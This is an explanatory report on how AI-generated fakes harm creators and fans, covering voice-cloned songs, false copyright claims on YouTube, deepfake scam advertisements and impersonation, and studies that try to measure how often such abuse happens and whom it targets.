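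Andersen's essay gives strong evidence of abuse without AI, and in it she predicts abuse with AI. The technical part of her prediction has largely come true, as the flood of Grok images showed, but that doesn't mean extremists have used such tools on her comics.

A generator could also weaken her legal position. The people who changed the words in her comics reused her drawings, but a generator could make a new comic in her style, with a racist caption, that might copy nothing copyright protects.

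### A drawing that a viewer finished first

The artist AT streams in Korean on Twitch. On 11 October 2022, AT was painting Raiden Shogun, a character from the video game *Genshin Impact*, for a live audience. One viewer used an AI generator to complete an image of the unfinished painting and posted the result on Twitter. Kotaku's *Thief Steals Genshin Impact Fan Art Using AI, Demands Credit From Creator* reports that this happened six hours before the stream ended.

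AT finished the painting and posted it. The viewer then accused AT of using the AI picture as a reference and demanded credit, citing as evidence that AT had posted five or six hours later.

The times were roughly right, but it was the viewer who had copied AT. A painting takes hours to finish and an AI image takes seconds to generate, so the copy could easily appear before the original. The stream had given the viewer something to copy, but AT was fortunate that an audience had also watched the painting take shape there, which was the best proof of who had made it. Fans and other artists were angry, and the viewer deleted the account.

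After this, one artist advised others to record their work in progress, and several said they would stop streaming their work as they made it. Someone who draws alone can also keep dated drafts. But strangers who see an accusation on social media are more likely to compare two posting times than to ask for the drafts.

### Murphy Campbell's songs

Murphy Campbell, a folk singer from North Carolina, faced both imitations and false ownership claims in early 2026. In January she found songs on her Spotify profile that she had never uploaded. She had performed them on YouTube, but the vocals on the Spotify versions sounded wrong. She concluded that someone had taken her performances, made AI covers in her voice and released them under her name.

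O'Brien (2026), in *A folk musician became a target for AI fakes*, ran one of the songs, "Four Marys", through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably AI-generated. Detectors can be wrong, but these results agree with what Campbell heard. She eventually got the fakes off her profile by becoming what she called "a pest". At least one stayed on Spotify under a second artist also called Murphy Campbell.

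Fraudsters also presented AI music as the work of Irish singer-songwriter Gemma Hayes, according to the Irish Times' *Gemma Hayes on becoming a victim of AI fraud* (2026). *Scammers have been inserting fake songs onto real artist's pages on Spotify* (Bonk, 2026) reports that a loophole in music distribution lets scammers collect royalties from fake songs on real bands' pages.

On 25 March, the day Rolling Stone published an article about the fakes, someone using the name "Murphy Rider" uploaded videos to YouTube through Vydia, a company that distributes music to online platforms. The videos never became public, but they were used to make Content ID claims against several of Campbell's own videos. YouTube notified her that she was "now sharing revenues with the copyright owners" of the music in her performance of "Darling Corey".

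Nobody owns the songs themselves. One of them, "In the Pines", dates back to at least the 1870s. But a singer can own the copyright in her own recording of an old song, so if the claims matched Campbell's performances, she probably owned the rights.

Vydia had dropped the claims and banned the user by 4 April, when O'Brien's article appeared in The Verge. YouTube declined to comment. Vydia's founder, Roy LaManna, said the company had no connection with the AI songs or with "Timeless IR", an entity linked to them, and that the two incidents were separate. Rude Vulture, a website that quotes Campbell, however, reports that Vydia distributed the AI songs and then made copyright claims on her videos. Campbell named "Timeless Sounds IR" as the uploader of the songs.

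According to Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026), LaManna had argued on LinkedIn on 3 April that an AI cover could not have triggered the claims, because Content ID needs an exact match. He thought someone had probably noticed that Campbell's recordings were missing from the music-recognition databases and decided to "file the song first".

He is probably right that the claims did not depend on AI, since Murphy Rider could have submitted copies of Campbell's genuine recordings. But we still don't know who Murphy Rider was. The maker of the AI songs presumably had her recordings already and could have used them for the claims too. A stranger could also have read the Rolling Stone article and recognised an easy target. The shared date makes some connection with the article likely, but it fits both explanations. Vydia's denial is more credible about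 its own role, which it could check in its records, than about whether one person was behind everything.

LaManna also said that only 0.02% of the more than six million claims Vydia had filed through Content ID were found to be invalid, a rate he called amazing by industry standards. That is still about 1,200 claims, not counting any false ones that nobody noticed or contested.

### Why the first to register has an advantage

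To use Content ID, a claimant supplies a reference file and states that it owns the material. Software reduces the file to a digital fingerprint and compares it with other people's uploads. A match is good evidence that two files contain the same recording, but it doesn't show who sang it. If Campbell has not registered a recording and a stranger registers a copy, her own video looks like the infringement. She then has to contest the claim, even if her video is years older than the stranger's file.

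Many small creators can't register directly with Content ID. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports 7,626 approved rightsholders, of whom 4,454 used the system that year. Independent musicians generally need a distributor to register for them, and the same route was open to Murphy Rider. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, cites earlier research to argue that platforms have long enforced copyright for powerful corporations at the expense of independent artists, including YouTube creators and fan-fiction writers.

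False claimants can also use YouTube's ordinary removal request, a takedown notice that any copyright owner can send. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) compares the two procedures.

| | Content ID claim | Removal request |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | Approved rightsholders, including distributors acting for others | Anyone who says they own the copyright or represent the owner |
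| The video | Usually stays up | Comes down, and the channel gets a strike |
| Advertising money | Can go to the claimant, but YouTube holds it during a dispute | Stops, because the video is gone |
| Who answers the creator's objection | The claimant, within 30 days | YouTube checks the objection, then the claimant has 10 US working days to show that it has sued |

When a creator disputes a false Content ID claim, the person who made the claim reviews the dispute first. The claimant can uphold the claim, release it or let it expire, according to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*. If the claimant upholds it, the creator can appeal.

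In 2025 YouTube processed about 2.5 billion Content ID claims. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of them, or 0.51%, and won 67% of those disputes, which removed about 8.7 million claims. Not all of these were false, because YouTube counts a dispute as won if the claimant doesn't answer in time. The undisputed claims weren't necessarily correct either, since a creator may not notice a claim, may fear a strike, or may decide that a few dollars aren't worth the trouble. Rightsholders chose to take the advertising money in more than 90% of cases, so a false claim can bring in income without alarming the creator as a missing video would.

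Some false claims come from carelessness. Google's *Transparency Report* separates deliberate abuse from invalid claims, which can happen when a partner registers something it doesn't own exclusively, such as a song that uses a licensed beat. Another musician who uses the same beat legally may then get a claim from the musician who registered the song.

Something similar may have happened to the musician Samantha Shokin. Gault (2026) investigated her case in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell*. During the pandemic, Shokin recorded 50 seconds of the Bulgarian folk song "Bre Petrunko", and her YouTube video of it reached 125,000 views. In 2025 or 2026 she learned that the company Loopmasters had been selling her recording in a pack of samples and that dozens of electronic tracks contained her voice. Loopmasters apologised and began paying her royalties.

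In October 2026 YouTube removed a creator's video and gave her channel a strike because a company called Media Nov Records had claimed the recording. Media Nov told 404 Media that it ran 500 YouTube channels. The four channels that 404 Media examined held hundreds of videos of repetitive electronic music with AI-generated pictures. The company also advertised automated takedowns and "AI-powered content recognition". Its website gave its founding year as 1996, but company records gave 2025.

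Shokin twice sent YouTube a counter notification, the formal objection to a removal. YouTube refused both, writing the second time that it was "unclear to us whether you have a valid reason". It advised her to contact the copyright holder, in practice Media Nov, which did not answer her or Loopmasters.

The company replied after a reporter contacted it, and blamed its spam folder for the delay. TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026) reports that the company asked Shokin for proof of ownership and mentioned rights connected with a composer who had popularised an arrangement of the song in 1963. It withdrew the request within minutes, saying the video had "not generated revenue or received views". YouTube restored the video about a day later, but Media Nov said it still intended to take legal action over the underlying dispute.

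Media Nov never said which work in its catalogue had matched Shokin's recording. It may have been a track that sampled her voice from the Loopmasters pack. Software comparing that track with her video would find a real match, and if nobody checked which came first, the company would accuse Shokin of copying her own voice. Alfred Steiner, a copyright lawyer who spoke to 404 Media, suspected that the company was using automated tools to file far more requests than it had a right to. Shokin could not easily have told such a mistake from deliberate fraud, and she could not get a person to look at her evidence.

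### How a dispute can reveal an address

A harasser can also use a false removal request to obtain an uploader's personal details. To get a video back, the uploader has to submit a counter notification with their full legal name, physical address and telephone number, and YouTube passes it to the claimant. YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification* explains that the law requires this because the claimant needs to know whom to sue.

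A claimant has to disclose less personal information than an uploader who disputes the claim. According to YouTube's *Contact information in copyright removal requests*, YouTube may share a claimant's name and email address with the uploader, but it keeps the claimant's physical address and phone number confidential unless someone requests them in a lawsuit. A claimant who uses a false identity may reveal nothing. A streamer who has kept her address secret for years must choose between disclosing it and giving up her video.

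YouTube's *Complaint for Violation of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (2019) alleges that Christopher Brady of Nebraska used false identities in January 2019 to claim four videos from two creators who made videos about the game *Minecraft*. The case did not involve generative AI. According to the complaint, Brady supplied links to other copies as "proof" that he had made the originals, and YouTube removed the videos and gave each channel strikes. YouTube generally closes accounts that get more than two strikes. Brady threatened to file a third claim against one creator unless they paid him $150 through PayPal or $75 in bitcoin.

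That summer, Brady sent four more notices, this time against a *Minecraft* creator he seemed to be quarrelling with online. The creator filed a counter notification on 4 July, which gave Brady the creator's home address. On 10 July the creator announced that someone had swatted him with a false emergency call. YouTube alleged that Brady had sent the notices to get the address and had then used it for the swatting.

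The case ended in a settlement that October. Brady apologised, admitted sending dozens of false takedowns and agreed to pay $25,000, according to EFF (2019), a digital rights group. His reported admission did not include the swatting, and because the case settled, YouTube never had to prove its allegation in court. The dates make the connection plausible but are circumstantial evidence.

Brady's method needed only a web form and some copied videos. AI could make false evidence of ownership more convincing, because a generator can finish someone's work before the original appears, as happened to AT. Automated tools can also find targets and send notices in bulk. YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of the removal requests sent through its web form in 2025 to be likely false claims of ownership. TorrentFreak reports that this was more than ten times the rate for YouTube's other copyright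 tools. YouTube has not said how many of these requests involved AI.

In the US, Section 512(f) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets people sue anyone who knowingly makes a false claim in a takedown notice. But Techdirt's *Guy Who Tried To Extort YouTubers With Bogus DMCA Takedowns* (2019) calls the section "effectively a dead letter", because lawsuits under it rarely succeed. A company that files notices automatically can say that it made an honest mistake. An anonymous harasser is hard to find. Brady had used at least 15 identities, and YouTube had the money and internal records to trace them. Even so, YouTube learned of his extortion only after the two creators described it publicly.

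A creator who wants to hide her address can have a lawyer send the counter notification, but that may cost more than the video earns. She can also take YouTube's short copyright course and wait 90 days for the strike to expire, but the video stays down, so a harasser who wanted it removed has succeeded.

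## How do fake creators and fake fans deceive people?

People who imitate creators for money often get it from fans. A follower may send $150 to a fake model, or buy a perfume because a favourite influencer seems to wear it. People also deceive writers by sending them comments from readers who do not exist.

Fraudsters copy a creator's likeness from published photographs and videos, which gains them some of the trust she has built. A follower in a parasocial relationship with her may check a message in her name less carefully than one from a stranger. The fraudster can then collect money through, for example, an advertisement, a private chat or a paid account.

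### From a TikTok video to a lost payment

Malwarebytes' *Scammers target OnlyFans users with deepfakes* (2026) describes a scheme that USA Today revealed in August 2026. The scammer copies a creator's photographs, animates them, adds a synthetic voice and posts the result from a fake TikTok account. In one video, which used a clone of the creator Elaina St. James's voice, her teeth were distorted and her eyebrows didn't move, but a fan scrolling on a phone could easily miss that.

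Posing as the creator, the scammer then directs the fan to a private conversation on Snapchat, a messaging app, where other followers cannot warn the fan. The scammer offers exclusive content for a payment through Cash App, which people normally use to send money to friends. The money arrives within seconds and is very difficult to recover. The scammer then blocks the fan.

Some fans still don't realise what has happened, and they blame the real creator. Jessieanna Campbell told USA Today that she kept getting messages such as "Hey, why did you take my $150 and block me?" Another creator said that angry fans had come to her home and that she was now sometimes scared to leave it.

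Creators also say they have lost subscribers and the trust of genuine fans because of the fakes, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Clones of OnlyFans Stars Are Tricking Fans Into Paying* (2026). The lost income is hard to estimate, because a fan who paid an impostor $150 might not have spent it on the real person. Some creators also pay private companies to take down the fakes, and others spend time posting warnings. The fake OnlyFans page in Kylie Brewer's name also charged subscribers, some of whom may have thought they were paying her.

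An impostor can also use a creator's pictures without her name. Futurism's *Stolen Faces* describes how someone used AI and pictures of a creator called Bunni to invent a woman named Sofía and post as her on Reddit. Bunni had fans, but most people would not recognise her immediately, so her pictures were more useful to the impostor than a celebrity's. She suspected that the scammer wanted to draw people into private messages and ask them for money, but she had no proof. Reddit's moderators removed the account after she contacted them directly.

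Sharma and colleagues argue that attackers have a reason to target people whose voices are valuable but who have little legal or platform protection, such as lesser-known influencers and voice actors. Bunni's case and the OnlyFans scheme fit that argument, but they are too few to establish that smaller creators face a higher risk than famous ones.

### Advertisements the creator never made

In early 2024, followers of Michel Janse, a Christian influencer who posts about travel, home decor and wedding planning, warned her about a YouTube advertisement. It showed her in her own bedroom and clothes, describing the sexual problems of a partner called Michael. She had no such partner. The Washington Post's *AI hustlers stole women's faces to put in ads* (2024) reports that the scammers seemed to have altered her most popular video, an emotional account of her divorce. In Marketing Brew's *Deepfakes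 are spreading, putting creator and brand safety at risk* (2024), Janse called the 33-minute original "by far the most personal thing I've ever shared".

The advertisement led to a website set up that month and registered to an address in Brazil. Visitors then reached a long sales video that mixed pornographic clips with stock footage and promoted capsules for erectile dysfunction. The company that hosted the first page said its automatic checks had found nothing because that page contained no adult material. Janse's management company quickly got YouTube to remove the advertisement.

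This kind of advertisement can work on people who have never heard of the creator. Janse looked to them like an ordinary woman speaking frankly in her bedroom. The Washington Post reports that scammers look for videos of people who suit a particular sales pitch, because altering real footage is simpler and cheaper than making a fake from nothing. The video doesn't need to be popular either. Carrie Williams, a human resources executive in North Carolina, appeared in an advertisement for a similar product after posting a TikTok video with fewer than 1,500 likes. An old friend sent her a screenshot, but she searched for hours without finding the advertisement and first saw it months later, after The Washington Post had tracked her down.

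Other advertisements depend on the creator's reputation for good taste. In 2025 the podcaster Arielle Lorre learned from fans that a skincare company's TikTok video showed her praising a product she had never tried. She said that it "dilutes my brand and affects the trust I've been building", according to The Daily Dot's *Podcaster's likeness used for skincare ads on TikTok without her consent* (2025). Dazed reported that fans of the British influencer Molly-Mae Hague bought a £17.99 perfume from TikTok's shop after seeing fake videos of her recommending it.

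In September 2026 the lifestyle blogger Emily Schuman, who has more than 500,000 Instagram followers, found a fake advertisement for a weight-loss drug made from an old selfie taken in her car. Followers had written to ask about it because the endorsement seemed unlike her. Other fakes showed her promoting make-up and blood tests. SmarterArticles' *Deepfakes Did Not Steal Your Face* (2026), a blog post based on a Guardian report, says that she and her manager had to press Meta for weeks before the drug advertisement came down. The post also points out that Meta had sold the advertising space and that the followers who found the fake were unpaid.

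### Olga Loiek's Russian doubles

Olga Loiek, a Ukrainian student at the University of Pennsylvania, started a YouTube channel in November 2023. In December she saw a video on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu in which a woman with her face and voice spoke Mandarin, a language Loiek doesn't know. The Washington Post reported that nearly 5,000 videos had spread across Chinese social media by the time she discovered the fakes.

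Loiek's AI doubles had several Russian names. One, "Natasha", stood in front of a picture of the Kremlin, called Russia the best country in the world and praised Vladimir Putin. Loiek, whose country Russia had invaded, said, "These are the things that I would obviously never do in my life." The doubles also thanked China for supporting Russia and sold Russian candy, according to Diviggiano in *In China, AI transformed Ukrainian YouTuber into a Russian*. Mind.ua's *In China, artificial intelligence has turned a Ukrainian YouTube vlogger* reports that the fake accounts had hundreds of thousands of followers.

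Scammers had done the same to other women. In *Looking for Love in China*, Li describes fakes of the Swedish influencer Lana Blakely and of Katharina Pistor, a law professor at Columbia University whose lectures were on YouTube. The fakes of Pistor praised the Chinese army, told Chinese men that Russian women would make good wives, and sold Russian goods.

Li considers the videos part of a long tradition of Chinese propaganda that uses admiring foreigners to make Chinese audiences proud of their country. The messages fit that tradition, but Li does not identify who ran the accounts. A trader with no political aims might have used the same messages to attract viewers who would buy candy. Most viewers were probably not already fans of Loiek, and the fakes deceived them into following, and perhaps buying from, a woman who did not exist.

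### Fake giveaways

In October 2023 a TikTok advertisement appeared to show MrBeast, the world's most popular YouTuber, offering new iPhones for $2. The BBC noted that MrBeast became famous by giving away cars, houses and cash, and had once handed out iPhones at Halloween, so an offer that would usually suggest a scam was more believable coming from him. His name and a blue verification mark appeared inside the picture, but TikTok displays the uploader's real account name separately, so a careful viewer could have spotted the difference. TikTok said it had removed the advertisement within a few hours.

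Scammers were still using MrBeast's name in 2026, sometimes with much cruder fakes. Engadget's *Threads' ubiquitous Mr Beast spam is part of a massive crypto scam* (2026) describes accounts on Threads, Meta's social network, that replied to popular posts with a blurry screenshot of an invented newspaper article. The article announced a MrBeast promotion and included a website address. Zach Edwards, a researcher at the security company Infoblox, linked the accounts to more than 10,000 fake cryptocurrency casinos.

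An Engadget reporter entered the promotional code from one of the screenshots, and the website displayed a $3,000 prize. Withdrawing it required a credit card number or a cryptocurrency wallet address. Edwards said such sites usually show players false winnings and then encourage them to deposit more of their own money. Krebs on Security (2025) had described a network of more than 1,200 similar sites, some of them advertised with MrBeast's name, that offered a $2,500 credit and kept whatever cryptocurrency players deposited.

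Anyone can make such a screenshot without AI, and the scheme depends much more on MrBeast's reputation than on a convincing picture. It isn't clear how many people lost money. A few of the Threads accounts had nearly a million views in 30 days, but many of the casino sites had very little traffic.

### How much fans lose

The most detailed figure for a single deepfake scheme comes from one that impersonated a businessman rather than a creator. In November 2026, a fake YouTube livestream showed an AI-generated Elon Musk promising to double any cryptocurrency that viewers sent. Hundreds of customers of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase tried to send money within about two hours, according to CyberSec24's *Fake Elon Musk Livestream Pushes $4.7 Million Crypto Scam* (2026). Coinbase said it blocked about 91% of the attempted transfers, worth $4.7 million. If that percentage refers to the value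 of the transfers, about $460,000 got through. Viewers who used other exchanges may have lost more.

US government figures are much larger but cover many kinds of fraud. KION, a California television station, cites data from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, showing that reported losses among people over 60 from cases above $100,000 rose from $55 million in 2020 to $445 million in 2024. The FBI's 2025 total for the same age group was $7.7 billion, according to da Costa in *Mark Cuban Accuses Facebook of Running AI Deepfake Scams*.

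Neither figure separates fake creators from other fraud, so they can't be used to estimate what fans lose. People over 60 are also not typical of a streamer's audience. Many fans probably never report a loss, especially if it was small or they had been trying to buy sexual content. Campbell's followers complained to her, but official totals would include their complaints only if they also reported them to an agency.

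Some fans are deceived without losing money, such as anyone who played the fake tracks on Murphy Campbell's Spotify page and believed she had recorded them.

### Can fans recognise a clone?

Creators mostly hear from people who doubt a fake advertisement, because those who believe it have no reason to write to the creator about it. Janse took comfort in how quickly her followers had spotted the fake. One wrote that the woman in the advertisement "didn't look like you, but it was you". Schuman's followers were suspicious too.

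Experiments avoid this problem by testing everyone. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 studies in which people tried to tell real voices from fake ones. In many of them, participants were right 60% to 80% of the time. If half the recordings are fake, guessing gives 50%. Some results were worse, including 42% in a study of university students. Studies of fake video have had similar results, with people often doing little better than chance.

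In the study closest to a fan's situation, Barnekow and colleagues cloned the voice of a professor whom the participants knew. Participants correctly identified the clone only 37% of the time. They chose among five answers, including "no idea", so this is not necessarily worse than guessing, and the result concerns just one professor. Still, knowing the voice did not make them good at spotting the fake. Familiarity may even make a clone more convincing, if listeners recognise the voice and stop looking for problems.

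Gohsen and colleagues also ran experiments with 30 people and cloned voices of four well-known British and American newsreaders. They suspected that distraction, which is common on social media, would make fakes harder to detect. In the first experiment, participants did a simple memory task while they listened, which had no general effect on their accuracy. In the second, they watched news footage that did not show the speaker, and they detected the fakes significantly better. Unlike a fan scrolling through videos, however, the participants knew they were supposed to look for fakes.

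The older studies may also overstate how well people can now detect fake voices. Several used fake voices from collections published between 2017 and 2021, and voice cloning has improved greatly since then. Listeners' average accuracy could differ by up to 20% depending on the software used to clone the voice.

On the other hand, people listening to a short recording of a stranger can judge little except the sound, whereas fans know facts about a creator's life. Janse's followers could recognize a fake without hearing a flaw in her voice because they knew she wasn't married to a man called Michael. Results on strangers are therefore weak evidence of whether fans will notice a fake that is out of character. They are more relevant when a fake does what the creator normally does. OnlyFans creators really do sell exclusive content and MrBeast gives away phones, so fans have to spot fakes of these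 offers from visual flaws, the account name or the way the money is requested.

Warning people about a deepfake may not stop it from influencing them. Malwarebytes reports that in three experiments at the University of Bristol in 2026, most participants still relied on deepfake content after learning that it was fake.

### Readers who do not exist

Archive of Our Own (AO3) is a non-commercial site with more than 15 million fan works. Its writers aren't paid, and comments are often the only response they get. Regular commenters sometimes become friends or help edit later stories.

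Since April 2024, writers there have received comments that seem to be written by software, according to Columbia News Service's *Fanfiction Authors Say AI Comments Undermine Vital Reader–Writer Connections*. Rose Ding had been away from the site for a year when she posted a short story for her favourite anime character's birthday. The first comment said it was clear "from the last few chapters" that she was no longer passionate about the story. She was so upset that she thought about deleting her account.

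She then shared the comment on Xiaohongshu and found that other writers had received the same message. It also contained no details from her story, so she suspected a bot. The identical wording is good evidence that the comment was spam, but not that AI wrote it, because a spammer could paste one prepared insult under thousands of stories. However, the Organization for Transformative Works, the nonprofit that runs AO3, believes that AI has contributed to an increase in spam.

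Many of the comments accuse writers of using AI. They often promote AI editing tools or services that claim to detect AI-written text. The supposed reader makes a writer worry about her work or reputation, then advertises a solution. Like a fan who pays a fake creator, the writer wants the relationship to be real.

AO3 has added filters and limited how quickly people can post comments, especially without an account. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor who helped found the nonprofit and volunteers on its legal committee, said that only about one scam comment in a hundred now gets through. Writers can also flag likely bots or turn off comments from people without accounts. These measures sometimes affect genuine users, one of whom complained that the site had blocked them from commenting on their own work.

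The site does not plan to ban AI-generated stories. Qiao Chu, the nonprofit's secretary, said there was generally no conclusive way to identify them unless the author disclosed using AI. Tushnet warned that detection tools could wrongly flag translations and work by people writing in a second language. A falsely accused writer therefore can't disprove the accusation by running her story through a detector.

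Ding still writes fan fiction but is more cautious with people she meets through comments. "I really want to hear human voices," she said.

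## How often does this happen, and to whom?

There is still no reliable count of creators who have faced AI-made fakes or copies of their work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that harms such as AI-made scams, blackmail and intimate images are well documented, but that there is still limited systematic data on how common and severe they are. Researchers have counted files on a website, incidents in the news, and people who report abuse in surveys. These counts are hard to compare because one incident can involve millions of files and one person can appear in hundreds of them.

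### Forty-one days on 4chan

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examines archived threads from 4chan's board for sexual requests, dated 27 January to 8 March 2026. People there typically post an ordinary photograph of someone and ask others to make a sexual image or video from it. The 3,661 threads held 49,874 pictures and videos. The researchers classed 24,105 of these (15,902 images and 8,203 videos) as AI-made sexual imagery of real people.

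The researchers first used software to discard images with no sexual content, such as the original photographs. A commercial detector then identified 13,539 images as AI-generated. Such detectors can miss a genuine photograph in which AI has changed only the clothes, so the researchers trained another detector to find these, and it added 2,363 images. They checked 200 videos by hand, found that over 98% were AI-made sexual content, and included all the videos in their count.

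The detector for altered clothes made no mistakes in its test, but the test used only 42 images. None of these steps checked whether the person in a picture exists, so the total may include some invented people. There are probably few of them, because users of the board mostly ask for pictures of real people.

The researchers then divided the items by whether they showed a celebrity, and did the same for 16,876 requests.

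| | Celebrities | Non-celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Videos | 39.7% | 60.3% |
| All items | 44.2% | 55.8% |
| Requests | 25.2% | 74.8% |

Influencers with more than 10,000 followers on one platform counted as celebrities, so an illustrator with 8,000 would count as a non-celebrity, like the requesters' classmates, colleagues and former partners.

In practice, the division was rougher than that. The classifier used Google's Gemini model to try to identify the person from the face and then check the answer against the whole picture. According to its instructions, which did not mention followers, professional photographs with good lighting were more likely to show celebrities, while ordinary people's photographs might have messy backgrounds and uneven lighting. A streamer with 50,000 followers who films in an untidy bedroom could easily be classified as a non-celebrity.

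The classifier labeled 88 of 100 test images correctly. If it had the same error rate on the full set and all its errors went in the same direction, the true share of non-celebrities could be between about 44% and 68%, so it is not certain that most items showed non-celebrities. The result for requests is more certain, because 74.8% would still be a majority after an error of 12 percentage points.

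Cui and colleagues contrast their 55.8% with 4.7% in earlier research and conclude that abusers have shifted towards ordinary people. Such a shift is plausible, since a single photograph is now enough to make a fake, but some of the difference must come from where the researchers looked. Much of the earlier evidence came from MrDeepFakes, which allowed only deepfakes of celebrities, while 4chan's board has no such rule.

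The percentages are also shares of items, not of people. The celebrity items showed 2,700 different people, and the ten most targeted accounted for 15.7% of those items. The non-celebrity items showed far more people, though nobody counted how many, and most of them appeared only a few times.

The researchers used the commercial detector to estimate which models people had used. It attributed 42.4% of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to Flux, and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open model that can animate a single photograph. These figures exclude pictures in which AI only removed clothes, because the detector often misclassified them as real photographs.

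A few people made a large share of the material. About 91% of posts on the board were anonymous, but 61 people who used a name each posted at least five items. Together they posted 4,981 items, or 20.7% of the total, and one of them posted 780. Requests peaked when that person opened new threads. Production could be even more concentrated, since nobody can tell how many people posted the anonymous items.

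Face-matching software found a matching reply to only 22.6% of requests, though it probably missed some. Some producers also turned down certain targets. One refused requests for celebrities and people from Instagram, which would have spared many creators but not the requesters' acquaintances.

The study covers a public board over six weeks. It leaves out private groups and most of what people make with nudification apps but never post.

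### Incidents in the news

Counts based on news reports cover more kinds of abuse but depend on what journalists notice. In *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), Marchal, Xu and colleagues at Google analysed 191 cases reported between January 2023 and March 2024. About 6% involved harassment or intimidation, and 27% involved attempts to influence public opinion. The researchers described the clips of voice actors reading out their own addresses as rare and apparently new, and warned that content creators faced a growing risk of targeted abuse.

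The 6% figure is now mainly of historical interest, and it was probably an underestimate even at the time, because the researchers sorted cases by the abuser's goal. They counted sexual images of adults 11 times under profit and eight times under harassment. A streamer would probably feel harassed by someone selling fake nudes of her, but the researchers would have counted the case under profit.

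More recently, Resemble AI, a company that sells deepfake detection, counted 821 incidents in the first half of 2026 by examining 1,760 news reports, according to Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks*. About one in six involved sexual imagery of adults or children. Riverfront Times puts the number of AI-made files at about 3.46 million.

The Tom's Guide headline linking Grok to most of the attacks is based on a figure of 87%, which is Grok's share of the files that researchers could trace to a particular tool, not of the incidents. Riverfront Times connects the figure with the estimate that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Three million is 87% of 3.46 million, so one estimate of one event seems to account for almost the whole result. Also, three of those 11 days were in December 2025.

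Incident counts can miss an enormous increase in the number of images. Resemble AI's *The 2025 Deepfake Threat Report* (2026) counted 1,567 incidents in 2025, or about 784 per half-year. The total for the first half of 2026 was only 5% higher than that average, even though most of the flood of Grok images came in those six months.

The counts depend just as much on how each company defines an incident. Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers* reports that IdentifAI, another detection company, found 3,165 incidents in March 2026, almost four times what Resemble AI found in six months. The two companies are clearly counting different things, and both have a commercial interest in showing that deepfakes are common.

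Neither total shows how many of the victims were creators. Resemble AI's *Deepfake & Agentic AI Incident Database*, a continuously updated list of about 2,400 incidents, classifies 34% of victims as private individuals and 33% as public figures or celebrities. It has no category for creators, and a streamer could fall into either group. Of its 273 incidents of intimate imagery of adults, 146 targeted private individuals and 121 public figures.

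### Why these counts give no rate per creator

The V.O.I.C.E. study of voice misuse shows that even a simple total is hard to get from incident data. Sharma and colleagues searched four public and government sources for reports that combined words such as "voice" or "audio" with words such as "clone" or "deepfake". They found 734 incidents and kept 569 after reading them. They divided the victims into the general public (235), high-profile people (150), celebrities (112) and voice actors (61).

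These groups add up to 558, which is 11 short of the total of 569. According to a footnote, the celebrity group includes 29 overlapping cases in which the voice actors were well known. If those cases are also among the 61 in the voice actor group, voice actors account for 11% of the total, but the groups cover only 529 different incidents and 40 are missing. If they are not, voice actors were involved in 90 incidents, or 16% of the total.

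A creator's risk of being targeted is the number of different creators affected in a given period divided by the number who could have been, so even a perfect count of incidents would not show it. For example, if 61 different voice actors were affected in one year, the rate would be 1.2% in a population of 5,000 voice actors but 0.12% in a population of 50,000. Incident databases don't include the size of the population. They also miscount the creators affected, because they may list the same person several times and they omit anyone who told nobody.

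Asking people directly can show how often this happens, and to whom, only if the sample is representative. Sharma and colleagues also collected 1,067 reports from 187 volunteers, an average of almost six each, but some described harms that people only suspected or expected. More than half of the volunteers were voice actors, whom the researchers had approached through a professional association. The reports therefore can't show whether voice actors face more abuse than other people.

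In the 2021 survey of US creators, 24% had seen faked or manipulated material about themselves. This comes closer to a rate, but the survey predates the current generative AI tools.

### What people report in surveys

Surveys of the general population can estimate how common such abuse is, but not its rate among creators. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports a survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries in mid-2023, with quotas for age, gender and region so that the samples would resemble each country's population. It found that 8.0% said someone had digitally altered their face or body without permission, since they turned 18, to show them nude or in a sexual way.

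The survey then asked those people whether the material included a video and, if so, whether it was a deepfake. Of all respondents, 2.2% reported that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a deepfake video of them, and 1.2% reported that someone had made one. The 2.2% is sometimes misquoted as the share of people whose images someone has faked. It also covers sharing and threats, and it leaves out still pictures, so a nudified photograph would count only towards the 8.0%.

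People can report only the fakes they know about. On 4chan, images of non-celebrities rarely left the thread where they first appeared, so many of the people in them probably never found out. The survey took place more than two years before people could ask Grok to undress someone in a public reply, so current rates may be much higher.

### Counting copied works

Copied works are even harder to count than fake images of people. Marchal and colleagues recorded 12 instances of intellectual property infringement and three of counterfeiting. Of the 12 infringements, seven involved text, three audio and two images. Illustrators were already suing image-generator companies during those months, so the news reports evidently covered very little of the copying that artists were complaining about.

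Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count. Counting every imitation of an artist's style would give a much larger number than counting only infringements. Hawkins and colleagues' count of 34,439 models of real people avoids this problem, but these models are tools for imitating a likeness, and one file can produce any number of pictures.

Platform figures are also hard to interpret. YouTube's 2.5 billion Content ID claims in 2025 include ordinary reuse of music and video and may miss covers in cloned voices. A streaming service could count the impersonating tracks it removes, but that number would rise if its detection improved, even if scammers uploaded no more than before. To estimate how many fakes remain, the service would also have to check a random sample of the tracks still up.

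### Which groups are hit hardest?

The evidence is strongest for women, at least for sexual fakes that circulate publicly. Hawkins and colleagues found that 96% of the models of real people in their sample depicted women. Cui and colleagues used links on 4chan to find 864 sexual LoRA files for imitating particular people, and 98.6% of the files depicted female celebrities. In the harassment cases that Marchal and colleagues collected, everyone targeted with sexual images was female.

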